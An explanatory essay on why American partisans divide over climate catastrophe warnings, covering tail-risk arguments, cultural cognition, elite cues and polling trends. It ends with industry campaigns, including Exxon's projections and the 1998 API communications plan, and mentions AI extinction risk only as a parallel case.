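# Cultural worldview, party identity and public responses to warnings of climate catastrophe, with the case of AI risk

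## Climate catastrophe warnings and the rival explanations of why people divide over them

In the United States, Democrats mostly accept that human activity is warming the planet and support action against it, while Republicans are more often sceptical. The parties also disagree over warnings that warming could end in catastrophe. Social scientists have offered competing explanations for the divide, including ignorance of the science, loyalty to a group and its way of life, the example of party leaders, and industry money. People who already trusted different sources might also have divided without any of these influences. The question of why people divide over such warnings now arises for AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, because experts are again warning the public of a disaster that nobody has seen.

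### Why uncertainty can be a reason to act

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its preindustrial level. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C, and it did not rule out higher values. Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C. Such uncertainty might make people want to wait until scientists know more.

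Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argued that this gets things backwards, because damage accelerates as the planet warms. They cite a formula that the economist William Nordhaus has favoured, in which warming of $T$ degrees costs the following share of world output:

$$d(T) = 0.0035\,T^2 - 0.0045\,T$$

If warming were certain to be 3 °C, the loss would be 1.8 percent. If it were equally likely to be 1 °C or 5 °C, the average would still be 3 °C, but the expected loss would be 3.2 percent, because 1 °C brings a gain of 0.1 percent and 5 °C a loss of 6.5 percent. Uncertainty alone adds 1.4 percentage points to the expected loss, and all of the expected harm comes from the 5 °C case.

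The same thing happens with more realistic curves. When Lewandowsky and colleagues kept average sensitivity at 3 °C but widened the spread around it fivefold, the chance of exceeding 5 °C rose from 0.06 percent to 14.5 percent. The chance of a reassuring result, under 2 °C, also rose, to 42.5 percent. But if damage accelerates with warming, sensitivity below the average reduces damage by less than sensitivity equally far above the average increases it.

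A tail risk, named for the thin ends of a probability curve, is an outcome that is improbable but so harmful that it matters to the decision. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument for considering such risks in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that when researchers are unsure how the climate system works, their curve keeps a "fat tail" even after they have learned from the data, so extreme outcomes stay more probable than they would be under a bell curve. These outcomes can then matter more to the decision than all the outcomes nearer the middle.

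### Why the argument depends on trust

Nobody can observe how fat the upper tail of the distribution for climate sensitivity is. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a bell curve with a fat-tailed curve after fitting both to a median sensitivity of 3 °C and a 15 percent chance of 4.5 °C or more. The bell curve gives a 2 percent chance of 6 °C or more, while the fat-tailed curve gives 6 percent. For 10 °C or more, the bell curve gives less than one chance in a million and the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4 percent. Weitzman described putting probabilities on the upper range as "little more than conjectural speculation". Where there is no experience to draw on, analysts have to rely on prior beliefs that are largely subjective.

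A weather forecaster earns trust by being right about rain a few hundred times. An expert who warns of a 1.4 percent chance of ruin, perhaps centuries away, has no such record, and if the ruin never comes, that will hardly count against the estimate. The mathematics of Lewandowsky and colleagues holds whatever one's politics, but someone has to supply the spread and the damage curve, and people who distrust that source can easily reject the conclusion. As Lewandowsky and colleagues point out, opponents of climate policy also appeal to uncertainty, by emphasizing the chance that the problem turns out milder than expected.

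Knowing what the experts think does not close the gap either. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026), a review of research on climate opinion, cites Josh Pasek's finding that 72 percent of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, while 36 percent believed it themselves.

### The rival explanations

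The most familiar explanation is the knowledge-deficit view, though a national survey by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found evidence against it. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, which reports the survey, calls this view the "science comprehension thesis". According to this view, most people know little science and judge dangers by quick intuition, so they react strongly to something vivid like terrorism and weakly to something remote and abstract like a warming atmosphere. If that is right, people with more scientific knowledge and more numeracy (the ability to understand and use quantitative information) should worry more about climate change and disagree less among themselves.

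One explanation for the divide is cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit the values of the groups one identifies with. The idea descends from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Their cultural theory of risk starts from the link between danger and blame. Once a community agrees that an activity is dangerous, it can restrict the activity and censure the people who engage in it. According to the theory, people therefore readily believe that conduct they already dislike is dangerous, but resist believing the same of their own way of life.

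Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves, and "grid" is how far rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan recounts that environmental danger was the theory's leading case. Individualists, who value commerce, expect warnings of such danger to lead to restrictions on it. Hierarchists take the warnings as an accusation against the people in charge. Egalitarians already blame industry for unjust inequality and readily believe it is dangerous too.

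Whether egalitarians are more fearful than individualists depends on the danger. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky describe a study, in an entry for the online library Econlib, in which egalitarians feared technology a great deal and social deviance much less. Hierarchists feared deviance but accepted technology that their own experts had approved. Individualists were relaxed about both but greatly feared war, which stops trade and brings conscription.

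To test the theory, Kahan and collaborators wrote two survey scales, and they call a person's position on the two scales a worldview. Respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with a series of statements. The scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism includes "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country," and the scale from individualism to communitarianism includes "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." An earlier set of questions, by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, scored each outlook separately, so one person could come out as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The theory makes no definite prediction about what such a person will fear.

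The newer scales also have problems. Douglas complained that they had an American feel, and Kahan suspects they would perform poorly in translation. An item about government interference is fairly similar to asking whether government should regulate emissions, so some correlation between the scale and climate opinion would be unsurprising even if worldview had no effect on that opinion.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this pattern to incentives. An oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who voices alarm about the climate may lose the company of coworkers, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither person's opinion has any measurable effect on the climate. Agreeing with one's peers is therefore safer, and people who are good at handling evidence should be better at finding reasons to agree. This is a form of motivated reasoning, which means handling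 evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, whether or not one is aware of it. Bayes and colleagues describe people doing this when they choose what to read, judge how strong an argument is, and look for flaws in whatever they would rather not believe. They add that people also want to be accurate, which works against this tendency, and how much each motive matters is an empirical question.

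Political scientists have a simpler account, in which people follow elite cues and the issue need not fit their values. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that tells people where their party, or the opposing one, stands. In 1971 President Nixon, a Republican, unexpectedly imposed wage and price controls, reversing his administration's previous policy. A survey of political activists was under way at the time, and Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight. Democratic activists, who mostly favoured controls already, barely moved, and the public as a whole shifted by about 10 points.

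John Zaller's model of how this works is called Receive-Accept-Sample. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching handout, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to "receive" messages about it, meaning they come across and understand them. People resist a message that clashes with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. In the last step, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people answer a pollster by averaging over whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment.

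Attentive voters should move together when leaders of both parties agree, and divide along party lines when the leaders split. Inattentive voters hear little from leaders, and their opinions shift without clear direction. Claassen and Highton tested this idea on abortion, race and social welfare in *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* (2009), and found that only well-informed citizens had responded as the parties' positions grew clearer.

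Two decades after proposing the model, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who wanted American troops to stay in Iraq, 11 percent backed government action on global warming, compared with 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out. No obvious principle connects the two issues, but a party could easily link them. Still, Zaller conceded that a single survey cannot rule out that informed people reasoned from their own values to both positions. He also conceded that politicians choose positions partly by guessing what voters will want, so their cues are partly an effect of the opinions they seem to cause.

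Another explanation starts earlier, with organised campaigns to cast doubt on the science. On this account, companies with an interest in fossil fuels, along with trade associations and think tanks, paid to make the science look less settled than it was. The tail-risk argument gave them an opportunity because its proponents admit uncertainty from the start. Such a campaign might persuade voters directly, or it might persuade politicians and commentators who then pass the message on as an elite cue, so this explanation and the elite-cue explanation can both be true.

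Finally, the division may involve no bias at all. A person who follows the ordinary rules of probability combines a prior belief with new evidence, and gives more weight to evidence from sources that seem more reliable. Two people who reason this way but start with different opinions of climate scientists can read the same report and still disagree. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, calls reasoning politically motivated when people weigh new evidence by how well it fits their political leanings. In practice, the two kinds of reasoning are hard to tell apart. A Republican who discounts a climate scientist may be protecting an identity, or may sincerely think, from past experience, that academics lean left and overstate environmental problems.

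### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who should be most divided | When the division should grow or shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | People who know the least science | It should shrink as information and education spread |
| Cultural cognition | People with opposed worldviews, above all those skilled with evidence | It should grow once the issue seems to threaten a way of life, and shrink if people can accept the science without that threat |
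| Elite cues | Partisans who follow politics closely | It should grow after party leaders take opposing sides, and shrink if they come to agree |
| Organised doubt | Audiences of the outlets and speakers that carry the campaign's message | It should grow after the campaign starts, and mostly in countries where it operated |
| Different prior beliefs | People who trusted scientists or government to different degrees beforehand | It should be there from the start and shrink as evidence accumulates, most slowly for catastrophes nobody has observed |

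People who know a lot of science also tend to follow politics, so a survey in which the best informed are the most divided counts against the knowledge-deficit view but does little to separate cultural cognition from elite cues. The timing of the divide is better evidence for separating them. If individualists and egalitarians felt much the same about global warming until their party leaders split, then worldviews alone cannot have been enough to divide them. A defender of cultural cognition can reply that an issue acquires its cultural meaning at some point in history, and Kahan does say that which risks divide a society depends on history. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any starting date will fit. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, looked for evidence in changes over time, differences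 between countries and an experiment that varied what Republicans in Congress appeared to believe.

### Sorting and overall change

Poll results on a divided issue are easy to misread, because a public can polarise without its average opinion changing. Suppose a public has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 25 people in each party are worried about the climate. Half of the public is worried, and the partisan gap (the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer) is zero. If 40 of the Democrats and 10 of the Republicans are worried some years later, the gap is 60 points, but half of the public is still worried. This change is called partisan sorting, because positions on the issue have lined up with party membership. If worry had instead risen to 35 people in each party, overall concern would have gone from 50 to 70 percent with no partisan gap.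 The two changes can also happen together, and a warning might raise concern across the country while driving the parties apart.

Sorting does not require anyone to change their mind about the climate. If 15 worried Republicans become Democrats and 15 unworried Democrats become Republicans, the result is the same 40 and 10. Researchers cannot distinguish this from voters adopting their party's view by using polls that draw a fresh sample each year. They need a panel survey, which asks the same people about both their party and their opinion each time.

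## Polls and votes: how American parties came apart on climate, 1988 to 2010

In 1997, Republicans and Democrats gave Gallup pollsters almost the same answers about whether global warming had begun. By 2010 they were 41 percentage points apart. In Congress, the parties had started to diverge on environmental votes about twenty years before the 1997 poll. An explanation of the divide has to account for both the early split in Congress and the later one among the public.

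### From Hansen's testimony to the 1994 election

Global warming became a national political issue in the summer of 1988. On 23 June James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The country was then in its worst drought for 50 years. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, attribute a surge in news coverage to the drought and that summer's congressional hearings. In August George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", so he evidently saw no harm in expressing concern about it.

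Bush was less enthusiastic about climate action once in office. Members of his administration publicly opposed a climate treaty in 1989, and the treaty he signed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro set no binding limits on emissions. The Senate approved it that October without a roll-call vote.

The parties still worked together on older kinds of pollution. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, notes that the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 passed the Senate without a vote against. The House passed another set in 1990 by 401 to 25. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, cosponsored the 1990 amendments. In 2015 he carried a snowball onto the Senate floor to mock the idea of global warming.

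These lopsided votes hid a slower separation between the parties. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100 each year on how often they vote the way it wants. *Keeping score on the environment* (Dykstra 2021) reports that House Democrats averaged 54 and House Republicans 37 in 1980. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) found that party has mattered more and more to these scores since the late 1970s. By 2016 the House averages were 94 for Democrats and 5 for Republicans, according to Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*, so the gap had grown from 17 points to 89.

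The scores are an imperfect measure because a committee drawn largely from environmental organisations chooses which votes LCV counts, and the mix changes from year to year. For 2025 it counted a record 66, and E&E News' *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* reports that these included President Trump's main tax and spending bill and votes on his nominees. Choosing more party-line votes widens the gap between the parties' scores even if no legislator has changed. The scores also cover every environmental subject, and in 1980 climate was hardly on the agenda. They are good evidence that the parties in Congress were dividing over environmental regulation in general, but weaker evidence of when they divided over climate.

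McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, date the decisive change in Congress to the 1994 election, when Republicans won control. The new leaders began to dispute mainstream climate science and to promote the few scientists who rejected it. Industry and conservative think tanks had begun their own campaigns a few years earlier.

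### The Kyoto debate of 1997

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without binding developing ones. Senators of both parties had opposed a treaty much like the Kyoto Protocol five months before negotiators agreed on it.

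The parties disagreed far more in what they told the public. On 6 October the Clinton administration held a televised White House conference to open its campaign for a treaty. President Clinton and Vice President Gore presented warming as a real threat, while many prominent Republicans questioned whether it was happening. Television news carried 224 stories on the subject between October and December, up from 12 in the previous three months.

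Krosnick and colleagues interviewed 688 adults by telephone just before the conference and asked 725 others the same questions between late December and mid-February. Public opinion as a whole hardly moved, with the share who thought the world had probably been warming going from 77 to 79 percent. But the gap between self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans on that question grew from 5 to 18 points, and their gap on whether the world would warm in future grew from 9 to 22.

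Only one side moved on each of these questions, according to the figures from Krosnick and colleagues, although they describe Democrats moving towards the administration and Republicans moving away. Belief in past warming rose from 73 to 87 percent among strong Democrats but barely changed among strong Republicans, going from 68 to 69 percent. Belief in future warming fell from 66 to 55 percent among strong Republicans and hardly changed among strong Democrats. Even after the debate, most strong Republicans still accepted that the planet was warming and would continue to warm.

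*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an earlier account by the same researchers in the magazine *Resources*, grouped people by how much they said they knew about the subject. Among those who knew little or nothing, the gap between strong partisans on past warming grew from 1 point to 20. Among those who claimed to know a moderate amount or a lot, it grew only from 9 to 11. The researchers reason that people with weak opinions are the ones who look to trusted leaders.

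This appears to conflict with Zaller's model, in which attentive people pick up elite cues first, but it may not, since a strong partisan can follow party leaders closely and know nothing about the atmosphere. The better-informed partisans were also already 9 points apart, and may have received their cues before the first interviews.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because the change in a gap combines the sampling errors of four separate percentages. If each survey included about 100 strong Democrats and 100 strong Republicans, the margin of error on the gap's growth from 5 to 18 points would be about 17 points either way. It would be wider still for the smaller groups divided by knowledge. The gap did grow on all four questions for which the study compares strong partisans, including two about policy, but the same people answered all four, so the four results are not independent.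 The study is best read as plausible early evidence of the split that later polls confirmed.

### Gallup's record from 1997 to 2010

Gallup asked the public several questions about global warming in 1997 and has repeated them in most years since 2001, always in March and with about 1,000 adults. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) breaks the answers down by party. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of Democrats, then of Republicans, with the gap in brackets.

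| Answer | 1997 | 2001 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 52, 48 (4) | 61, 49 (12) | 76, 42 (34) | 70, 29 (41) |
| Warming is due more to human activities | no figure | 70, 53 (17) | 72, 40 (32) | 68, 31 (37) |
| Most scientists believe warming is occurring | 52, 42 (10) | 66, 56 (10) | 75, 54 (21) | 68, 38 (30) |
| Warming will seriously threaten me or my way of life in my lifetime | 31, 20 (11) | 38, 25 (13) | 49, 26 (23) | 48, 16 (32) |
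| I worry a great deal about it | no figure | 45, 23 (22) | 50, 21 (29) | 45, 11 (34) |

Between 2001 and 2008 the partisan divide grew mostly because Democrats became more convinced about climate change, although Republicans also became much less willing to blame human activity. Between 2008 and 2010 both parties became more sceptical on every question in the table, but Republicans moved at least twice as far as Democrats.

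### Leaders who crossed the line, 2001 to 2008

George W. Bush promised as a candidate to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants, but in March 2001, two months into his presidency, he abandoned that pledge and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Republicans in Congress were not yet united behind him. In October 2003 the Senate voted on a bill from John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It failed by 43 votes to 55, with six Republicans in favour and ten Democrats against. A revised version failed by 38 to 60 in 2005.

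The public was already dividing by party on some climate questions while senators still crossed party lines. In March 2004, five months after the first McCain-Lieberman vote, 59 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats told Gallup that the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming. The gap had grown from 10 points in 1997 to 38.

Democrats were growing more worried about climate change before Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, often blamed for making climate a Democratic cause, opened in May 2006. The share of Democrats who worried a great deal rose from 35 percent in March 2004 to 51 percent in March 2006. Over the following year, the share rose another 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, so the gap scarcely changed. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, writing for Big Think after Gallup's first survey following the film's release, nevertheless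 thought that talk of a looming crisis was stirring Democrats and leaving the great majority of Republicans unmoved.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether warming had begun rose from 24 to 34 points between March 2007 and March 2008, after Gore's film had won an Academy Award and he had shared the Nobel Peace Prize. If each poll includes 300 people from each party, however, the year-to-year change in the gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the 10-point rise could be due to sampling error. Annual polls of this size can establish a trend over several years, but they cannot show that a film caused it.

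In the spring of 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement for a climate group Gore had founded. They said they disagreed about a lot but agreed that the country must act. McCain was then winning the Republican nomination, and The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) describes his climate position as nearly identical to Barack Obama's. According to *Partisan polarization on climate change* (2016), a reposted Vox article, Dunlap and McCright speculated in 2008 that a McCain victory might change Republican leaders' position on climate, but he lost. In 2011 Gingrich, by then seeking the presidential nomination, called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

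### Waxman-Markey, the Tea Party and Bob Inglis

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national system of tradable emission permits. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, point out that the bill needed those Republican votes to pass, and that Senate negotiators later worked as hard to win over doubtful Democrats as they did to win over Republicans. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it died in 2010.

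Meanwhile the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that formed early in 2009, was pressing Republicans from the right. Dunlap and colleagues report that it immediately opposed climate legislation, and that its supporters were considerably more sceptical about climate change than other Republicans.

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from a very conservative district in South Carolina, lost his party's nomination in a primary runoff in June 2010, winning 29 percent of the vote against Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor. Inglis had voted against Waxman-Markey, but he accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax to fund a cut in payroll taxes. He has blamed his defeat above all on his stand on climate. He had also voted for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008 and criticised other conservatives, so it is unclear how many votes he lost over climate. Even so, other Republicans could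 easily take his defeat as a warning against taking a similar stand.

### Whether politicians or voters moved first

On the environment in general, politicians divided by party before the public did. Members of Congress were dividing from the late 1970s, while Guber cites many surveys from that period in which party and ideology had only a modest effect on the public's environmental concern. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national study, a significant partisan gap over environmental spending opened only in the early 1990s.

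There is less evidence on climate itself, but it favours the view that voters followed their leaders. Egan and Mullin write that Republicans and Democrats responded with similar concern when the issue first drew political attention. The gaps between them were still small in 1997, when Republican leaders in Congress had already been disputing the science for more than two years. If the Kyoto surveys are right, strong partisans then moved apart within three months of a loud quarrel between the parties' leaders.

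After 2001 it is much harder to tell whether politicians or voters moved first. Both groups were dividing by party at the same time, and an annual poll cannot show which of them moved in a given spring. After 2008, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42 to 32 percent by March 2009. The House had not yet voted on Waxman-Markey and the Tea Party was only weeks old, so neither can have caused that drop, though Obama's election might have. The Inglis race is an example of primary voters influencing politicians. Dunlap and colleagues note that political scientists still disagree about how much of the parties' separation began with party elites.

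Republicans and Democrats also grew further apart on other environmental problems. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar partisan divisions opening over air and water pollution, toxic waste and the loss of rainforests. This makes it harder to explain the split over climate by something special about the issue, such as its remoteness or the uncertainty of its worst outcomes.

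### The recession, party switching and the wording of questions

The recession that began in December 2007 is an obvious rival explanation for the fall in concern about climate change over the next few years. It fits the worry figures rather well. Between March 2007 and March 2010, the share who worried a great deal fell from 58 to 45 percent among Democrats and from 24 to 11 percent among Republicans. Both drops were 13 points, so the gap between the parties stayed at 34 points.

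Over the same three years, by contrast, the share who thought warming had begun did not change among Democrats but fell by 17 points among Republicans. A recession could explain this difference only if it made Republicans in particular more willing to doubt a problem that looked expensive to fix. The leak of climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia in November 2009, which critics called "Climategate", may also help explain the later part of the fall.

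Some of the movement in Gallup's figures may also come from people changing party. White Southern conservatives were leaving the Democrats throughout this period, and moderates were becoming rarer among Republican politicians. But people switch parties too slowly to explain the sharpest change, the fall from 42 to 29 percent between 2008 and 2010 in the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun. For departures alone to cause that fall, 18 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave the party in two years, all of them people who thought warming had begun. Switching could have contributed a good deal more over the longer period from 1997.

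Differences in question wording can make a trend misleading when it combines results from different pollsters. In March 2026 Gallup asked whether rising temperatures were due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes, and 64 percent chose human activities. The same month, the Pew Research Center offered three statements, including one that there is no solid evidence of warming, and accepted "not sure" as an answer. In that poll, 48 percent chose the statement blaming human activity. Had the two polls been ten years apart, a careless reader would have mistaken the difference for a sharp fall in public belief. A milder question also makes the parties look less divided. The National Survey on Energy and the Environment (2025) asked only whether there is solid evidence that temperatures are rising, and 52 percent of Republicans and 94 percent of Democrats agreed.

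### The gap in 2026

In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans attributed warming to human activity (*Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). That gap grew from 37 points in 2010 to 62 in 2026. Over the same period, the gap grew from 41 to 54 points on whether the effects of warming have begun, and from 32 to 56 points on whether warming will threaten people's own way of life.

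Most of that growth came from Democrats. The share of Republicans who think the effects have begun was 29 percent in 2010, recovered to 41 percent in 2016, and is now 28 percent. The share who worry a great deal has fallen to 6 percent, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

Pew's figures show the same pattern. *Americans on what causes climate change* (Pew Research Center, 2026) finds that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, attribute climate change to human activity, compared with 66 and 20 percent in 2016. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change.

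About four in ten Republicans under 30 told Pew that human activity is the main cause of warming, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 or over. Age made no difference among Democrats.

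## Company and think-tank records: the campaigns to cast doubt on climate science

Organised opposition to climate policy in the United States began in 1989. Eight years later, in the Gallup poll, Republicans and Democrats still gave nearly the same answers about global warming. Oil, coal and electricity companies paid for much of the opposition, and conservative think tanks took part. Leaked memos, tax returns and archives have revealed much about what these organisations knew, what they planned and how much money they had, but it is harder to establish whether they changed public opinion.

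### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, began researching the effects of carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in documents by the company's scientists from 1977 to 2003, a total of 16 from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed publications. They counted a projection as accurate if its rate of warming matched the rate later observed, within statistical error.

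Ten of the 16 projections passed, or ten of 12 if scenarios from the same graph count as one. When Supran and colleagues allowed for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide levels, 12 of the 16 passed. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for 18 models from universities and government laboratories in roughly the same period.

So Exxon's scientists knew about as much as anyone else did, but they didn't know in 1982 that the projections would come true. According to an internal briefing that year, there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence" of warming yet, and scientists were unlikely to detect any before 1995. This didn't make the company's scientists doubt that warming would come. The margin of error on their projections was about 21 percent, too small to include zero warming, and their median estimate of when human-caused warming would become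 detectable was 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported detecting it in 1995.

### What the companies told the public

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents, including internal papers, scientific articles and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from the *New York Times*. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that warming is real and human-caused or expressed doubt about it. They treated doubts about the existence of warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubts about the human role as reasonable up to 1995. Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed articles and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

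The figure for internal documents depends heavily on that allowance. Without it, 17 percent simply acknowledged human-caused warming, 22 percent doubted it and 61 percent did some of both. Nearly all the internal documents also date from before the IPCC's first report in 1990, while the advertorials start in 1989, so the study partly compares two periods. Comparing publications from the same years is fairer. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, company scientists published papers that accepted human-caused warming while the advertorials questioned it. A 1997 Mobil advertorial called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

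ExxonMobil has replied that it never hid its research and points to more than 50 published papers. Supran and Oreskes accept that the company did not suppress the science, but they object that a typical paper had at most a few hundred readers, while the advertorials reached millions.

Exxon's vice president of research and development later disputed the study's methods in the journal that had published it (Swarup 2020, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*). Swarup's main objections were that the study blamed Exxon for advertorials Mobil had bought before the merger, and that Greenpeace, which had compiled the advertorials, had cherry-picked them. Inside Climate News recounts both objections in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*.

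The objection about Mobil has some merit. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon, so in 1997 the contrast was often between Exxon's private papers and Mobil's advertisements. But Mobil had also been warned. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) quotes a 1983 Mobil report that raised the possibility that melting ice would lift sea levels by 15 to 20 feet. The merged company also continued to express doubt, and maintained in 2000 that science could not yet confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels.

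Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded to the charge of cherry-picking in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, for which they searched the newspaper's archive and examined 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 72 percent expressed doubt, a somewhat smaller share than in the original sample. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Exxon paid for a critical review that Swarup cites, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in lawsuits against the industry.

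### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition, the first large industry coalition against climate policy, drew more of its members from coal and electricity than from oil. The National Association of Manufacturers set it up in June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony, and it grew from 16 members to 79 within two years. Brulle (2022) calculates in *Advocating inaction* that electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up 45 percent of the membership on average, and oil and gas companies 15 percent. By 1990 the coalition's three arguments were that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to act too.

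In December 1995 the IPCC concluded that there was "a discernible human influence on global climate". That month the coalition's own scientists advised it that nearly all the scientific arguments of the contrarians (the few researchers who rejected mainstream climate science) were false. The coalition nevertheless joined critics in attacking Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter behind the IPCC's conclusion, whom they accused of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended him, and governments endorsed the report the following July. BP left the coalition in October 1996.

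The coalition then relied mostly on the economic argument. It helped build support for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and in September 1997 it joined other trade associations in a $13 million advertising campaign against the coming Kyoto treaty. The advertisements, whose theme was "It's not global and it won't work," warned of higher petrol prices. The coalition itself was fairly cheap to run, with recorded spending of $8.3 million from 1994 until it wound down in 2001.

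### The 1998 plan and the Luntz memo

In April 1998, four months after negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, held a workshop on how to stop the Senate from ratifying it. Participants included people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several conservative groups. The resulting draft, the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), leaked to the press that month.

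The planners thought their side had relied too much on arguing from the treaty's cost, which made the United States look selfish. They wanted to stress scientific uncertainty instead. They wrote that they would have succeeded when ordinary citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and this recognition had become part of the "conventional wisdom".

Companies are not very credible when they question science that threatens their profits, so the next step was to find scientists to do it. The plan called for recruiting and training five scientists who did "not have a long history of visibility" in the climate debate. They would brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets, appear on talk radio and write opinion articles for newspapers. A new data centre, with a budget of $5 million over at least two years, would provide them with material and give grants for advocacy.

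Finally, the planners wanted journalists to give these scientists equal standing, and listed "balance on climate science" in the media among their criteria for victory. A reporter who cannot judge a technical dispute can still be fair by quoting someone from each side. But if 95 scientists agree and five do not, an article that quotes one of each suggests an even split. This works even if the dissenters persuade no other scientists, as long as they are available for interviews.

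Similar efforts had begun by the early 1990s. In 1992 the Global Climate Coalition held a press conference with two well-known contrarians, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, the day before the IPCC was to present a report. A 1991 strategy from the coal and electricity industries, which Supran quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

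The 1998 plan was a draft that still needed funding, and it does not show that anyone carried it out. Brulle found no sign of a significant public relations campaign that year by the Global Climate Coalition or its advertising partner. Most member companies thought the Senate would block the treaty and did not want to pay for a campaign. Some of the groups in the plan later received oil money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated in *Smoke, Mirrors & Hot Air* (2007) that ExxonMobil gave nearly $16 million to 43 organisations that questioned climate science between 1998 and 2005.

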